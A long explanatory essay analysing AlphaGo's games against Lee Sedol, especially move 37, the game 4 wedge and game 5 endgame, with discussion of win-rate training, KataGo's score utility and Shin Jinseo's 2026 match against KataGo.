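KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, sometimes misses the best move even in positions where that move can be proved. *Analysing KataGo*, a 2024 study, tested it on endgame puzzles for which an exact solver can calculate the best move, and found that it scored 90.8 percent on one set.

These misses give little reason to doubt its evaluation of move 37. Puzzles with a provable answer demand exact calculation, which Wu calls the weakest part of modern programs. He says top professionals can still occasionally out-calculate them in sharp fights. Programs are far better than people at what he calls smooth positions, which offer many reasonable moves with different trade-offs. He puts move 37 in this category. There were no critical tactics around P10, and the likely continuations were easy to see. The hard part was judging whether the resulting shapes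 would help Black over the next 50 to 100 moves.

For this reason Wu disagrees with people who credit the move to brute calculation. He thinks a player would choose P10 only with a good feel for the positions it leads to, and that AlphaGo's feel for them was better than a professional's. He sees this as a difference of degree, like the one that lets top professionals find moves by intuition that strong amateurs would never consider.

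Wu doubts that anyone can put the reason for the move into words. An explanation might satisfy a reader's curiosity without being the real reason. This is a problem for Fan's account, and for Kierulf's, in which the shoulder hit made sense of the early peep and helped Black gain ten points of territory. Both men describe real benefits of the move, but P7 would also have supported Black's stones in the lower right, and neither explanation shows why P10's benefits should outweigh P7's. That would be unsurprising if other moves were about as good as P10.

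KataGo also evaluates positions as if players like KataGo would finish the game. Lee was a human playing under a time limit, and he may have found one position harder to play than another that KataGo rates as equal.

### Whether the move decided the game

In a post marking the tenth anniversary of the match, Hassabis wrote that move 37 "proved to be decisive". He said that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, repeated the claim on 11 March 2026 in an article about his post, adding that this had become clear with time but citing no analysis of the game.

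The claim has some support. A stone on the fifth line faces the centre, and the British Go Association reported on the day of the game, in *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016), that AlphaGo had outclassed Lee in some of the middle-game play there. The winning margin may also have been small. Accounts range from a few points, in the same report, to more than ten, so ten points of territory around the stone could have made up the whole margin.

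But those ten points cannot all count towards move 37, because an ordinary move would also have gained something. The story that the stone at P10 proved well placed a hundred moves later has a similar problem. AlphaGo chose its later moves to make use of that stone. If it had played P7, it would have chosen moves that made use of the stone there, which could also have looked well placed a hundred moves later. AlphaGo also did not predict the finish in detail, since its search typically extended only a little more than 50 moves ahead.

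It helps to work out how a good move could be decisive at all. Imagine a perfect judge who knows the true value *V* of every position for Black. When it is Black's turn in position *s*, the value is already that of the position after Black's best move:

$$V(s) = \max_a V(s_a)$$

In an accurate evaluation, Black's best move leaves the value of the position unchanged, and any worse move lowers it. The value rises for Black only when White makes a mistake. A brilliant move therefore never appears as a jump, and the flat evaluation that Wu reports shows only that P10 was not an error. The evaluation would have been just as flat if P10 had been the only move that saved Black.

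Wu's other observation weakens Hassabis's claim. If Black had several moves of about the same value, the game would have been about as good for Black without P10. Lee's reply did not lose anything either, so whatever turned the game in AlphaGo's favour must have come later.

AlphaGo's own data suggest that it began game 2 rating its chances slightly below even. Garlock quotes the September commentaries as finding it "clear from AlphaGo's data that it prefers White", and AlphaGo had Black in that game. It would therefore have needed mistakes from Lee to get ahead. According to the American Go E-Journal, Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo was confident of winning from the midway point. The game lasted 211 moves, so its midpoint was about move 105, nearly 70 moves after the shoulder hit.

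Redmond and Garlock reviewed the game again in the video *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), and viewers' comments on it describe which decisions professionals thought were important. One viewer remembers that Lee's first regret after the game was a cut at E5, in the lower left, where he could have played F4. Takao Shinji, commenting in Japan, reportedly thought the fight there had clearly favoured White and could not see what AlphaGo was trying to achieve. The viewer had agreed with him until Redmond explained how Black could squeeze from the centre. Two viewers also recall that Kim Myungwan was amazed by AlphaGo's move at D14, on the left side. According to one of them, Kim said that if AlphaGo knew this move worked, it knew the entire board and Lee had no chance.

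These are viewers' memories of what professionals said years before, without any figures from a program, but they are consistent with each other. E5 is ten columns away from P10, on the other side of the board, and Lee blamed himself for a choice he made there. If Takao's reported opinion was typical, human players also misjudged who had won that fight. A lost fight that looked like a success better explains how Lee fell behind than a shoulder hit he answered correctly.

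Move 37 could still have contributed to Lee's loss through its effect on him. He spent more than 12 minutes on his reply and was short of time by the end, when Yoo Changhyuk thought he made the mistakes that lost him the game. Fan wrote of game 5 that AlphaGo's "constant, unfeeling rhythm" can easily unnerve an opponent. But players at this level often think for ten minutes over a difficult position, and Lee found a good move in that time. With ten more minutes later on, he could have spent three minutes instead of one on five of his overtime moves. That might have prevented a mistake, but nobody can show that it would have.

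DeepMind had earlier placed less emphasis on Move 37. In an April introduction to AlphaGo's style, it described the program's greatest strength as "not any one move or sequence" but the perspective it brought to every game (Google DeepMind, 2017). That description is closer to Wu's account than the anniversary post is.

### The story ten years on

Other anniversary accounts from 2026 are accurate on some points and careless on others. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026), who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, correctly describes the one in ten thousand figure as the estimated chance that a human would have played the move. She does not claim that the move won the game, though readers may infer this from her accurate statement that Lee took more than 12 minutes to respond "and went on to lose". *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* (2026), from the Czech publication SMARTmania, also treats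 the figure as a prediction about people, and pairs move 37 with Lee's equally improbable move 78 in game 4.

Kyunghyang Shinmun adds that AlphaGo played the shoulder hit after long thought. This is doubtful, since AlphaGo played at an almost constant speed. In game 5, by Fan's clock times, it used 26 minutes on its first 24 moves and 51 minutes on its first 45, a little over a minute a move. In game 2, Lee was the one who thought for a long time. El Balad's *"الحركة 37" التي غيرت الذكاء الاصطناعي تتكرر الآن في كل مكان* (2026), an Arabic summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says the program placed its stone "in position 37", but 37 is the move number. According to the summary, the article presents the move as a first glimpse of the future of AI and says that such surprises are now common in medicine, engineering and programming.

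The popular story is right that the move astonished professionals, that some of them took it for an error, and that hardly any human would have played it at the time. Later programs have also confirmed that the move was good, which commentators in 2016 could not know. They do not support the idea that it was the only good move or that it won the game. Wu adds that other surprises since strong programs became available have changed how professionals play much more.

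Professionals can nevertheless now play the shoulder hit as a reference to AlphaGo. On 29 April 2026, at an event in Seoul marking AlphaGo's anniversary, Hassabis played a short game against Shin Jinseo, with ten minutes on the clock. Kim (2026), in *'알파고 아버지' 허사비스 "AGI 시대 5년 내 도래"*, reports that Shin's move 18 resembled AlphaGo's move 37. The game stopped after 29 moves when the time ran out. Shin was playing an amateur at a ceremony, so his choice doesn't show what he would risk in a tournament. Asked about the programs afterwards, he said that even AI had not yet found the right answer to Go.

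## Game 4, where AlphaGo's strange moves really were mistakes

Three days after move 37, which looked bad but turned out to be good, AlphaGo made several moves in game 4 that looked bad and really were mistakes. Lee had already lost the match when the game was played on 13 March 2016. He played white and won when AlphaGo resigned after 180 moves.

### The wedge

Lee took territory early and let AlphaGo build a large, loosely enclosed area in the centre, which he would later have to break into. Japanese players call this style amashi, and White uses it more often than Black. The day after the game, Redmond compared Lee's approach to that of Shuwa, a 19th-century Japanese master who would jump into such areas and whose stones were almost impossible to kill (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). Redmond said Lee had been trying something similar since game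 2, but it had not worked until game 4.

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). By move 77, Lee had a few loose stones in the middle of AlphaGo's area and would lose unless he could use them effectively.

At move 78 Lee played L11, a wedge between black stones at K11 and M11. AlphaGo could have threatened to capture the new stone at once, from below at L10 or from above at L12. It instead played K10, directly below its own stone at K11, which left Lee's stone under no immediate threat. Lee's group in the centre eventually broke out, and AlphaGo's position collapsed.

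### The value network's 70 percent

During the game, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo had become confused on move 87 and that DeepMind was in trouble. He then corrected himself, writing that the mistake was move 79 and that AlphaGo had only come to that realisation around move 87. NPR (2016) also reports his clarification that words like "thought" and "realisation" referred only to the output of the value network, which was around 70 percent at move 79 and "dived" on move 87.

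AlphaGo's estimate showed it comfortably ahead from move 79 to move 86, a span of four moves by each player, although by Hassabis's account it had already made its fatal mistake. The 70 percent estimate was not necessarily wrong before AlphaGo played move 79, because it still had a good reply. If that move, K10, lost the game, the estimate should have fallen straight afterwards.

At the press conference, Hassabis put it more gently, saying that AlphaGo "was pressured by Lee's brilliant play into making some mistakes", according to beSUCCESS. One player on a Go forum found "pressured" an odd word for a program that feels no pressure, and said AlphaGo would probably make the same mistake again if Lee repeated his moves. Another thought the change of wording was good public relations, since Hassabis had consistently praised Lee.

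### Why AlphaGo answered badly

AlphaGo's policy network gave the wedge at L11 a probability of one in ten thousand, the same as it had given move 37. The search divides its simulations among the possible moves roughly in proportion to these probabilities while their results look similar. Out of 100,000 simulations of Lee's options after move 77, only about ten would have tried the wedge, compared with 30,000 for a move with a probability of 30 percent. Ten simulations are far too few to read out a complicated fight, so AlphaGo had probably barely analyzed the wedge when Lee played it.

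This explains why AlphaGo did not anticipate the wedge, but not why it then answered wrongly. Once the stone was on the board, the move's low probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo had time to examine possible replies. At the speed Hassabis gave during the match, it could evaluate about 600,000 positions a minute.

Several strong amateurs argued about this in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum thread that apetresc (2016) opened on the day of the game. One suggested that AlphaGo normally starts its turn with analysis left over from earlier moves, but had to read the wedge almost from nothing. Another replied with a chart of the clock times, which showed that AlphaGo had spent its usual minute or so on move 79. He doubted that more time there would have helped, because AlphaGo's evaluation stayed high through several more turns of searching. The evaluation fell at move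 87, and AlphaGo did slow down then.

DeepMind could not explain the error that weekend. In *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*, Tracy quotes Hassabis as saying, "We're not sure what happened yet." Redmond went over the game with members of the team that evening and again at breakfast on Monday, and they were still trying to understand the error. Maddison told the University of Toronto that it was difficult to identify the exact weakness that led to the loss.

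Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones during the match, gave the closest thing to an official explanation in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June. Another player summarised the recording in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a discussion started by wineandgolover (2016). Huang's slide listed two possible explanations, each with a question mark.

One explanation was the horizon effect. A search can only look so far ahead, and if the refutation of a move lies beyond that point, the program evaluates the position as though no refutation existed. The other explanation was that the value network had trained on too few similar positions. This seems plausible because its training positions came from games that a network played against itself, and a network that rarely plays moves like L11 will rarely produce the positions that follow them. The value network would then have learned how such fights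 end between players who miss the key moves.

The two explanations are compatible. The search may have stopped too early and the value network may have been poor, and correcting either fault would have made up for the other. Huang said that the latest version answered the wedge correctly, and the summary suggests that DeepMind achieved this mostly by training the program more. A lack of similar positions therefore seems the more likely cause, but this is not conclusive, because more training improves almost everything about a network.

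Someone in the audience asked how many more weaknesses like this AlphaGo had. DeepMind could not easily have found them by itself, since the programmers had said after game 4 that they were not good enough at Go to test for them.

According to DW, Lee thought he had found two weaknesses in AlphaGo. He said that it had more difficulty playing Black and that it responded badly to unexpected moves. The second matches what Maddison said about the policy network. As for the first, AlphaGo's estimates did slightly favour White, but it had won game 2 as Black.

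### Moves that made no sense

After its estimate fell, AlphaGo played a series of moves that baffled commentators. According to The Verge's report, copied in The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, they wondered whether the moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work.

The commentators' caution was reasonable. Four days earlier they would have called such moves blunders without much thought. Since then AlphaGo had won three games, and some of the moves they had doubted, including move 37 in Game 2, had been part of those wins.

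There was evidence against these moves on the board, though. Some used up AlphaGo's own ko threats, the moves a player saves to win a ko later. One amateur pointed out that this could not have improved AlphaGo's chances even in a game against itself. Players can disagree about whether a fifth-line shoulder hit gains enough in the centre to make up for the territory it gives up, but a wasted ko threat gains nothing.

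9to5Google quotes an explanation from Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, and when it is behind, every reasonable move has a low chance. It then tends towards moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent answers at exactly the right point.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a sound move leaves AlphaGo with a 20 percent chance of winning. A crude threat leaves it with 17 percent if the opponent answers correctly, and 90 percent if not. If the opponent gives the wrong answer in one simulation out of twenty, the threat averages

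$$0.95 \times 17 + 0.05 \times 90 = 20.65 \text{ percent}$$

and the program prefers it. Lee would see the right answer every time, so against him each threat of this kind costs three percentage points. A human who is losing also sets traps, but usually chooses ones that a strong opponent might fall into.

Gu probably explains some of the moves, but his explanation doesn't fit the wasted ko threats very well, since the program gained nothing from them even if the opponent made a mistake elsewhere. They may be further signs that AlphaGo's networks were unreliable in the kind of position it had reached, as we would expect if Huang's second explanation is right.

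### The second thoughts about Lee's move

Move 78 drew immediate praise. Gu Li called it a divine move, or "God's move", according to a press conference question reported in *A Divine move in recent times?* (Shenzao, 2016). Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. The praise puzzled Lee, who told reporters that he had expected the fight in the centre to be easier and had begun to think he would lose again. He had looked for another move and found none.

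By Monday, Redmond had studied the game carefully and was convinced that the wedge did not work. Others had reached the same conclusion sooner. Kim Myungwan, commentating on the American Go Association's stream, had found nothing for White if Black answered from below at L10. Zhang Dongyue, a Chinese 5-dan, looked for a good continuation for White and found none. Cho Hyeyeon, a 9-dan, wrote later that the wedge did not work even though it combined several weaknesses in Black's position.

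An Younggil, an 8-dan, published what he considered Black's strongest line: Black L10, White J11, Black J10, White G11, Black F10, White K12, Black G10. The last move is the critical one because it protects Black against a cut at H14. In apetresc's thread, a strong amateur posted several variations in which White broke out after L10. He then watched Zhang's video, realised he had overlooked G10, and added that White was still in a hard battle.

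The refutation was hard to see during a live game. An admitted that he had missed L10 while watching, and the Korean broadcast did not cover it. A rumour spread that Gu Li and Ke Jie had found variations favouring Lee. Solomon, a 5-dan amateur in the same thread, then linked to both commentaries and pointed out that neither player had looked at L10. Some of the highest praise for the move came from professionals who had not considered the best answer to it.

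White could still have kept the game close after L10, though still behind. In one analysis posted in the thread, White gives up on the breakout, reduces Black's area at the top by about ten points and gains about fifteen on the right.

Solomon first suggested that Lee's wedge was a brilliant trick play, one that works only if the opponent answers wrongly. He soon withdrew this. A player who sets a trap in the opening usually passes up a better move to do it, but Solomon thought the wedge was Lee's best move in a bad position.

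His second view seems right, and it fits what Lee said. If Black was winning against any move White could make, a perfect judge of the game would rate them all as losing. A human player still has to choose, and the sensible choice is the move that is hardest to answer. AlphaGo and several professionals missed the answer to Lee's move. His decision to play it was excellent, though "divine" is too strong if it means that the move forced a win.

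Later programs mostly support Redmond's conclusion. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo's evaluation stays steady after move 78, with a comfortable lead for Black. An earlier experiment with Leela Zero supports the conclusion less clearly. In 2018 an amateur gave an early, small version of the program the position after move 77. It estimated Black's chances at over 80 percent and did not consider the wedge even after five million simulations. When he played the wedge, the program answered as AlphaGo had and kept playing AlphaGo's moves until move 83. It then played both sides from there, and Black won.

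So a second program had the same blind spot, which suggests that the problem was not peculiar to AlphaGo. The result also raises the possibility that Black could still have won after the mistake at K10 by playing better from move 83. This is weak evidence, because it is only one game, and a program that could not find the wedge may also have missed White's best moves after it.

### How observers could tell

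Nobody could refute move 37 on the day it was played. A critic could say that it gave White too much territory, but could not show a sequence that left Black clearly worse off. Move 79 could be refuted. A strong player could try L10 instead, follow the main lines for a dozen moves and see that White's stones had not escaped. That check does not depend on who won the game or on anyone's opinion of AlphaGo.

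This kind of check is possible only in tactical positions, where the outcome depends on whether particular stones live or die. Players could judge the ko threats by their value, since a move that loses something and gains nothing is bad under any theory of the game. Neither test would have worked on a move whose benefits came in the centre 50 moves later.

The drop in AlphaGo's own estimate of its winning chances was a different kind of evidence, available in 2016 only because Hassabis published it. A program's high estimate does little to show that its own move was good, but a later drop is more informative because it revises the earlier estimate in light of the moves that followed.

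The fall in AlphaGo's estimate at move 87 would not by itself have shown that AlphaGo had blundered. A perfectly calibrated program that gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning will lose three such games in ten, and its estimate must fall at some point in each loss. The fall also came eight moves late, so on its own it would have pointed to the wrong move, and Hassabis's first message did name move 87. The analysis of L10 fits his later correction, and together they make a strong case that the trouble began at move 79.

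These tests mattered because AlphaGo's odd moves continued to raise suspicion. In game 5, two days later, it again made moves that looked like mistakes, but it won.

### What strong programs still get wrong

More training fixed AlphaGo's answer to one move, but it did not make Go programs reliable in every sharp position, meaning one where a single wrong move can cost a large group of stones. *Analysing KataGo*, which tested KataGo on endgame puzzles, mentions a case from another board game, Awari. People had assumed that the two best Awari programs were almost perfect, but when researchers built a database of perfect play, they found that the programs played a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases.

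Researchers have also trained programs to beat KataGo. In one game in FAR AI's *Game analysis*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91 percent at move 248 and at less than 1 percent on its next turn, and it lost.

KataGo's developers responded to the adversarial games by training it on the positions it had misjudged. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, told Lantz that the best-known adversarial approach no longer works. He believes KataGo has many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. These are most likely to appear in very complicated life-and-death problems, which are about whether a group can avoid capture. Players collect such positions and send them to the developers for further training.

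In commentaries on his own championship games, Shin Jinseo has sometimes said he believes a different move is correct from the one KataGo recommends. In 2016 no professional could have disputed AlphaGo's moves in such detail, because none of them had the program at home. But most of KataGo's errors are now tiny. Morse thinks a perfect player would beat it by less than 14 points, and probably by no more than the value of komi.

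### Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026

Shin played his three games against KataGo in Seoul. His two-stone handicap gave him two black stones on the board before White's first move, and White received only half a point of komi. Morse values this advantage at about 18 points.

이 (2026), in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, reports that Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. He won the second with a strategy he had spent more than a month preparing, according to 정 (2026), in *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간*. He then won the third game and the match, on 21 July according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

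A strange move by KataGo affected the first game, much as move 37 had affected Lee. KataGo began by approaching a corner from an unusual distance. Morse thought this meant that KataGo was in its handicap mode, in which it plays more aggressively, as though its opponent could not look as far ahead. He says Shin thought so too, and expected moves designed to exploit him rather than the best ones. Shin played too defensively at first, then too aggressively, and lost a fight he had started in the centre. The organisers had not switched the mode on. Morse says KataGo would hardly ever choose such a move without it, and he cannot explain why it did.

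In the second game, Shin steered into a long, complicated joseki that filled much of one corner. He had memorised the correct replies while studying with KataGo, so he played it without error and left less of the board to fight over. Later he survived a fight with the program, which Morse says had never happened before. Viewers who ran KataGo at home with longer searches got different moves from the ones it played in that fight. Morse hesitates to call its moves mistakes, because it was losing throughout and they may only have reduced an already small chance of winning.

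Shin won the third game by 11.5 points after giving up about seven of his original 18. He gave up some of those deliberately to simplify the position. Professionals often play informal games at the same handicap against FineArt, another strong program. FineArt wins about nine in ten, and when the human wins, the margin is usually half a point and rarely more than three and a half.

Morse thinks Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, but KataGo was far better at judging which player the resulting positions favored. This agrees with David Wu's view that exact calculation is the weakest part of modern programs, and would help explain how Shin got through the fight in game 2. But it is one teacher's impression of three games, in which KataGo started 18 points behind and did not use its handicap mode. The sponsors want to hold the match every year, and next time may let KataGo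 use that mode and think during its opponent's turn.

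## Game 5 and moves that lose points but not the game

In game 5, on 15 March 2016, AlphaGo lost a group of stones in a corner fight. Commentators thought it was collapsing as it had in game 4 two days earlier, but it won. The game was the longest of the match, and Lee did not resign until only the smallest endgame moves remained, so it shows better than the other games how AlphaGo handled a narrow lead.

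Lee played Black at his own request, although the players would normally have drawn for colours. Fan writes in *Renewal*, his commentary on the game, that Lee had already beaten AlphaGo as White and wanted to show that he could win as Black too.

### The fight in the corner

By move 47, three white stones were almost dead in the lower right corner. AlphaGo cut between Black's stones at N6 with move 48. Lee tried to capture everything and soon ran into difficulty. Fan thinks Lee's safest reply to move 50 would have killed the white stones but lost him at least ten points. After move 57, many live commentators noticed that AlphaGo could connect its stones and that Lee would struggle to kill them. If the group had escaped, the game would have been over immediately. AlphaGo instead played T7, Lee answered at Q4, and the group died.

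Lee had used the tombstone squeeze, a tesuji (a local technique that players learn as a pattern). A player offers two stones for capture and then throws in another, which leaves the enemy group short of liberties, the empty points next to it. *Part 10* (2016), a blog's review of the game, calls it incredible that AlphaGo mishandled a pattern so common in the games it had trained on. The review quotes Hassabis, who posted during the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake and "didn't know a known tesuji". He later wrote that AlphaGo should have known it, since it often appears in professional games, and that Lee's follow-up was probably better than the program had predicted.

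In remarks that Hassabis published on Google's blog, Redmond said move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game 4. According to the blog's own summary, it could also have been "a creative and effective new move". The British Go Association reported that Redmond thought the mistake probably lost only about five points and was not fatal. Redmond blamed the cut at move 48, while Fan thought the cut was severe and faulted AlphaGo's choice ten moves later.

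### What AlphaGo's estimates showed

Fan had access to AlphaGo's data from the game and found that the program had not become confused as it did in game 4, and that its estimated win rate had barely changed when the group died. He gives the estimate at several points in the game.

| After move | AlphaGo's win rate | Stage of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 56% | The opening in the lower right is over |
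| 68 | Above 70% | White has walled Black into the upper right corner |
| 80 | 76% | Lee has turned back from the centre to save a group |
| 90 | 84% | Lee's attempt to reduce White's area has failed |
| 106 | 86% | White has protected a corner |
| 144 | 92% | The endgame is close |

Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo was trying to "claw it back", and Fortune's *Google AI DeepMind wins final Go match* (2016) quotes him after the game on AlphaGo's comeback from "the initial big mistake". None of the figures Fan prints shows AlphaGo behind. Hassabis may have been relying on the commentators, whom he credited at the press conference with spotting the mistake.

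A steady win rate alone does not show that losing the group was harmless. In game 4, the estimate stayed at about 70 percent for several moves after AlphaGo's fatal error. In game 5, however, the estimate kept rising, and the position on the board offers an explanation that professionals could check without the program.

The explanation is move 60, when AlphaGo, playing White, attached a stone at O17 to Black's position in the upper right corner. Fan writes that this would have failed earlier because Black had a strong counterattack. After the corner fight, White could answer that counterattack by linking up along the first line with the stones that had died, and Black would lose the outer stones. By move 68, White had therefore taken a large profit at the top and built a wall facing the centre. Fan suggests this may have been the compensation AlphaGo was aiming for, which is possible, since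 its search often extended 50 moves ahead, but it could also have reached it by chance.

Jasiek assessed the position after move 68 by counting. He gave Black 60 points of territory and two for prisoners, against 47.5 points of territory for White. After the komi of 7.5, his count put Black seven points ahead. He thought White's influence over the open top and centre should be worth slightly more than that, and called AlphaGo's strategy "superb". John Fairbairn, who has written many books about Go, replied on a forum that he believed most professionals would prefer White, because White's thick, strong shape gave it the initiative and no group on the board was really weak. Both men wrote after the game, but their reasons do not depend on AlphaGo's numbers.

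Two leading professionals, Mi Yuting and Park Junghwan, also returned to the opening of game 5, in a game that Uberdude, a strong amateur, describes in *11th Chunlan Cup*. Mi, playing Black, made an exchange on the right side before playing where Lee had played move 25. Uberdude thought this was a slight refinement that made AlphaGo's corner sequence less good for White.

Fan qualifies his defence of AlphaGo. He calls the choice at move 58 foolish from the human perspective of seeking the best move, and says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to wrap up the game. AlphaGo's preference for safe wins does not excuse this, because winning on the spot would have been safest. If AlphaGo had found such a win, its estimated chance of winning would have been close to 100 percent before move 58 and would have dropped afterwards. The estimate barely changed, so AlphaGo either did not find the win or rated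 the escape as less decisive than the commentators did. The commentators were probably right that it had a better move, but wrong if they concluded from the dead stones that it was losing.

The dead stones may also have helped AlphaGo by affecting Lee's later play. At move 79, Lee pulled a group back to safety when he could have extended into the centre. Fan thinks Lee would have extended in nine games out of ten, but felt he was ahead after his unexpected gain in the corner. AlphaGo also rated the extension higher, and it would have left the result uncertain. Nobody can confirm Fan's guess about how Lee felt, and AlphaGo already estimated its chance of winning at above 70 percent before that mistake.

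### The surest win and the largest win

Human observers thought the game was close even when AlphaGo estimated that it was very likely to win. After move 91, *Part 10* counted about 70 secure points for Black and 30 for White and described the game as still open, while AlphaGo's estimate was about 84 percent. Redmond said it was hard to tell at any point who was ahead. In Fan's account, the finish that AlphaGo had planned at move 144 left only a small gap, yet its estimate was 92 percent. These judgments are consistent because a lead of two or three points is small but can be nearly certain to last.

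Suppose a program has to choose between two moves. The quiet one wins by half a point 95 times in 100 and loses by half a point the other five times. The ambitious one wins by ten points 90 times in 100 and loses by ten points the other ten times. Their average margins are

$$0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45 \text{ points}, \qquad 0.90 \times 10 - 0.10 \times 10 = 8 \text{ points}$$

AlphaGo would choose the quiet move because DeepMind had trained it only on wins and losses, whereas a player who wanted the largest average margin would choose the ambitious move and lose twice as many games. Training on wins and losses made sense because, as *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains, a program that averaged scores could choose a small chance of a huge win over a large chance of winning by half a point, and would play worse.

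Professionals also want to win, and in a tournament a half-point win counts as much as any other, but they count points because they cannot calculate their chances. In *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, a forum thread from around 2017, Mike Novack argued that counting is the best approximation people have, since the move that keeps the most points usually also has the best chance of winning. Bill Spight replied that programs cannot calculate the true chances either. They estimate how often they would win under assumptions that nobody can inspect.

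Players call a move slack when they think it loses points. They are often right, but such a move does not necessarily make a win less likely. Commentators often did not know whether AlphaGo was ahead, so they could not tell a sensible simplification from an error.

### Points given away for nothing

Some of AlphaGo's slack moves did not make its win any safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace them to its win-or-lose training. They model the chance of winning as

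$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta L}}$$

where *L* is the expected lead in points, including komi, and *β* measures how certain that lead is.

Lee was about 2.5 points behind when he resigned. If White's lead was already that large at move 144, AlphaGo's 92 percent corresponds to a *β* of about 1. Giving up one point there would have cut its chance of winning to about 81 percent, so it had good reason to avoid losing points. In finished and nearly finished positions on a 7×7 board, the same researchers found values of *β* above 5. With *β* at 5, a lead of 2.5 points wins 99.9996 percent of the time and a lead of 1.5 points wins 99.94 percent. Losing a point then lowers the chance of winning by about a twentieth of a percentage point, compared with 11 percentage points at move 144. For a program that chooses moves only by win rate, a move that wastes a point is then almost as good as one that keeps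 it, and the program may choose the wasteful one.

Spight found a possible example at move 264 of game 5, where AlphaGo made a play worth one point when one worth 1.25 was available. He called it a misstep rather than a mistake because it did not lose the game and may not even have lost a point. He added that the same choice could have been decisive on a different board. *Part 10* also describes a clearly inferior move a few minutes before the end, while Lee was away from the board, and interprets it as a sign that AlphaGo predicted it would win anyway.

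People disagreed about whether this habit was dangerous. Jasiek argued in the same thread that a program with blind spots should keep every point it can, as insurance against an error like move 79 in game 4. David Wu, who later developed KataGo, agreed that programs were giving up points they might need. But he pointed out that a slack move only loses a game if the program has also misjudged the position, since otherwise it would have kept the points, so programmers could concentrate on correcting the misjudgments. This is good advice for someone building a program, but until the misjudgments are gone, extra points still help protect the program against them.

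A program that gives up points while ahead can lose if it has misjudged the position. In a 2017 game against Park Junghwan, the strong Japanese program Zen was ahead by about the value of komi, according to Kim Jiseok. It then gave up part of its lead, misjudged whether some stones were dead, and lost. Redmond discusses a game between two later versions of AlphaGo in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017). He says Master seemed to be "closing up shop" as though it were winning, and wonders whether it had misread a 60-move sequence.

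Slack moves probably did not cause AlphaGo's loss in game 4. IEEE Spectrum's *AlphaGo Wins Final Game In Match Against Champion Go Player* reports that members of the DeepMind team considered this explanation before game 5 but blamed the loss on Lee's unexpected wedge.

### Programs that count points as well

KataGo predicts the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as who will win. When it chooses a move, it adds a bonus for the score to the usual value of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For a final margin of *x* points, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the bonus as

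$$u_{\text{score}}(x) = c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the margin KataGo predicts before it starts searching, *b* is the width of the board, and *c* sets how much the score counts. For most of KataGo's main training run, *c* was 0.4. On a full-sized board, an extra point near the predicted margin is then worth about two-thirds of a percentage point of winning chance. The curve flattens further out, so KataGo gains little by risking a win for an enormous margin.

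If KataGo expected to win by five points, it would value the two moves from the earlier example like this:

| Move | Average margin | Value for winning | Bonus for score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 0.45 points | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.84 |
| Ambitious | 8 points | 0.80 | +0.04 | 0.84 |

KataGo would rate the two moves almost equally, while AlphaGo would clearly favour the quiet one. If both moves were certain to win, KataGo would choose the one that gained more points, which AlphaGo might have given up. Wu says he included the score bonus partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. An analyst can now see that a slack move loses points but barely changes the win rate, and does not have to argue about which of these a critic meant.

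Morandin and colleagues tested another solution on a 9×9 board. Their program can aim for a bigger win by playing as though it had fewer points than it does, so that it treats a comfortable lead as an even position. It made fewer inferior moves than Leela Zero, which was trained in the same way as AlphaGo Zero, and beat a professional-level player despite a penalty of six extra points. A program can therefore play at that level without wasting points in the endgame, and professionals had no need to look for a hidden purpose in the points AlphaGo gave up.

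### A surprise that nobody disputed

White's move 40 in game 5, a jump to N8, surprised the analysts as much as the loss of the corner group did. Fan writes that it was beyond what they had imagined, but that they all agreed it was right once they saw it. *Part 10* could not give a point value for the move either, but its assessment was that the move worked well with White's other stones.

Professionals accepted move 40 easily because it gave up nothing they could see. It strengthened White's groups and limited Black's, which helps whether a player wants a larger margin or a more certain win. Move 37 in game 2 seemed to concede territory on the right, and move 58 in game 5 left stones dead on the board, so players had to be persuaded that AlphaGo had received something in return. Fan wrote months after the match and with DeepMind's support, so he may have exaggerated how quickly everyone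 agreed.

Ke Jie took longer to change his mind about a cut that AlphaGo played in their first game in 2017. In DeepMind's *Day 1* (2017), he says the cut shocked him because it would never happen in a game between humans. When he analysed it afterwards, he found that it was very good and served at least two purposes at once.

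## AlphaGo's games against itself as evidence

AlphaGo would probably have beaten Ke Jie without its cut, so his loss doesn't show whether the cut was good. AlphaGo's games against itself are better evidence because the two sides are equally strong, so a bad move is more likely to lose the game. DeepMind published dozens of these games in 2016 and 2017, then released a tool that gave the program's win rates for thousands of openings.

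### What DeepMind published

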